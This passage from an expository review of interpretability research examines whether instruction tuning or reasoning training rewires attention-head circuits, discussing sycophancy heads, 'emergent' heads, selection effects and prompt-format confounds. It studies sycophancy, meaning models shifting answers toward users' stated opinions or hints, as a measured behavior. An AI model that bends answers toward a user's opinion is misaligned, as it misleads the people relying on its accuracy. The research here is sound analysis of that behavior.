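In the first three cases, the model does roughly the same thing with different text, and two of the ten heads change. In the last case, further tests showed that some of the new heads help suppress the correct answer, which is a different operation. The base and instruct models shared seven of the ten heads, so instruction tuning replaced one more head than a change of prompt format does, and far fewer than a change of mechanism does. This is stronger support for reweighting than a comparison with random lists, though it comes from one model and one behavior.

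The ten strongest early heads more than doubled in effect, but the researchers picked them for their strength in the instruct model, which favors a large increase, as in the selection problem described earlier. Across all the early heads, a line fitted to the heads' effects in the two models has a slope of 1.33, which suggests an increase of about a third. For the late heads, the slope is 1.01.

The effects are also shares of the total shift that an opinion causes. If an opinion affects the answer through several routes, these heads' share rises when another route weakens, even if their output doesn't change.

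The two models also received different prompt formats, plain text for the base model and its chat template for the instruct model. Gupta and colleagues show that format can change the apparent effect of tuning. When they tested base and instruct models in chat format, tuning appeared to make four of six models more likely to follow hints. In plain text, this increase disappeared or reversed in three of the four, because most of the base models had rarely answered correctly in chat format, which left few correct answers for hints to change. Running the instruct model on the sycophancy prompts without a template would show how much of the increase in the early heads comes from its weights.

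### Heads that look new after reasoning training

*Thinking Sparks!* reaches the opposite conclusion from most of these studies. It compares models before and after training on long worked solutions to math problems, and reports many "emergent" heads, which are in the trained model's circuit but not the original's. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, about half of them emerged within the first 100 training steps, and most stayed until the end. After a related kind of training, where a model learns from a stronger model's output, the circuit kept about two thirds of its original heads and gained a substantial number of new ones.

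As with the count of lexical task heads, a head counts as emergent only if it passes a cutoff. The study ranks edges with the same general method as Wang and colleagues, keeps a fixed number of the strongest, and counts the heads that these edges connect. Suppose only the top three of the following invented heads make the list:

| Head | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
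| A | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.29 | 0.33 |

Head D appears on the list and head C disappears from it, although neither score changed by more than 0.04. A head whose score rose from 0.00 to 0.33 would appear on the list in the same way as head D, but only that larger increase would show that training had given a head a role in a behavior it didn't contribute to before.

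One of the study's experiments suggests that at least some emergent heads were already active before training. The researchers halved the output, in the original model, of heads that emerged during reinforcement learning on school math problems. The model's score on one set of competition problems fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, while its scores on two other sets rose by about 4 and 7 points. If the heads had done nothing before training, halving their output would have made no difference. The competition scores are noisy, because that test has only 30 problems and the fall amounts to three of them, but the changes on all three tests suggest that the heads already had some function.

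The two circuits also come from different text. The researchers traced how the original model begins an answer in its usual style, such as "To determine the", and how the reasoning model produces an opening such as "Okay, so I have this problem". A head that supports a conversational tone could therefore appear only in the second circuit, even if its weights never changed. Tracing both openings in both models would separate the effect of training from the effect of the text.

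Disabling heads gave mixed results. In one experiment, disabling about ten emergent heads sharply reduced the trained model's scores, often to nearly zero, so those heads matter after training. In a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from a stronger one, disabling the emergent heads raised the score on the competition problems from 40% to 53%. Neither result shows whether the heads were absent before training, because the researchers disabled them only afterward.

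The study still provides useful evidence on the other side. Reasoning training teaches a model to produce long chains of intermediate steps, which differ more from ordinary text than replies to simple requests do, so it could well involve more heads than instruction tuning. The results fit the interpretation that training makes weak heads important. That would be a larger change than strengthening heads that already matter, because a new set of heads would then carry much of the behavior. By the first of the four questions, enough of these changes would count as rewiring even if every head had some effect before training.

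### Do tools built on base models carry over?

Pandere and colleagues argue that, because the circuit is preserved, methods for steering or removing particular heads that are calibrated on a base model should transfer directly to the instruct version. They didn't test this prediction.

There is some evidence that heads found in one version of a model also matter in another. The 72 heads found in LLaMA for the box task worked in three tuned models without adjustment. Gupta and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 general assistant examples, which was enough to make it follow hints in chat format. In that model, resetting eight heads they had found in Meta's separately tuned instruct version reversed 54% to 73% of the changed answers. A list of heads from one version of a model is therefore a good place to start in another.

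An intervention strength chosen on the base model is less likely to carry over to the instruct model. Suppressing Llama's context heads cut false answers by 31 percentage points in the base model and by 10 in the instruct model, so a developer would get about a third of the expected effect. For opinions from the user, the intervention could do more than expected, because the early heads that carry them have a larger effect after tuning. A tool that must remove an unwanted behavior almost completely could also fail because the base model's list is missing two or three important heads.

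Pandere and colleagues also tested without the chat template that deployed models normally use. An easy test of their prediction would be to choose five heads in the base model, suppress them in the instruct model with its template, and compare the effect with that of suppressing five heads chosen in the instruct model.

### When two mechanisms count as the same

Even if the lists of heads match perfectly, the heads may do different things before and after tuning. A model could find the apple by using the position of Box F, which came third, or by matching the label F. Both methods give the right answer on ordinary prompts and might use the same heads, so tuning could switch a model from one to the other without changing its accuracy or its list of heads.

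Prakash and colleagues built pairs of prompts in which position and label point to different objects, so that they could tell the two methods apart. They copied the output of a group of heads from one prompt into the other and checked which object the model named. The groups that carried position information in LLaMA also carried it in the tuned models. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than any overlap score, but it rules out only the alternatives the researchers tested.

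Circuits also leave out components that matter only when others fail. When Prakash and colleagues switched off the last group of heads in LLaMA, the whole model still answered 19% of the questions correctly, while the isolated circuit answered none, so some heads outside the circuit must have been able to help. Tuning could strengthen or remove these backups without changing the main circuit, and the difference would show up only when parts of the model were disabled or the prompt was unusual.

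Low overlap between the circuits of a base and an instruct model also doesn't prove that the models work differently, because two quite different sets of heads can each form a working circuit in the same model. In the untuned LLaMA, the circuits with 72 and 175 heads have an overlap of only 0.28, yet both are at least as accurate as the whole model.

The findings also depend on the choice of prompts. Sports questions make up 61% to 70% of the prompts in the study of contradicted facts, and Gupta and colleagues found that their circuit for multiple-choice questions played only a modest role when models answered freely. A single prompt on which two models behave differently under the same intervention shows that their mechanisms differ somewhere, but agreement on a thousand prompts supports sameness only for prompts of that kind, and only down to the smallest difference the test could have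 detected. A claim that tuning preserved a mechanism is most informative when researchers say beforehand how large a difference would count against it. For example, they could require that swapping the heads' outputs between the two models, in both directions, change no more than 5% of the answers.
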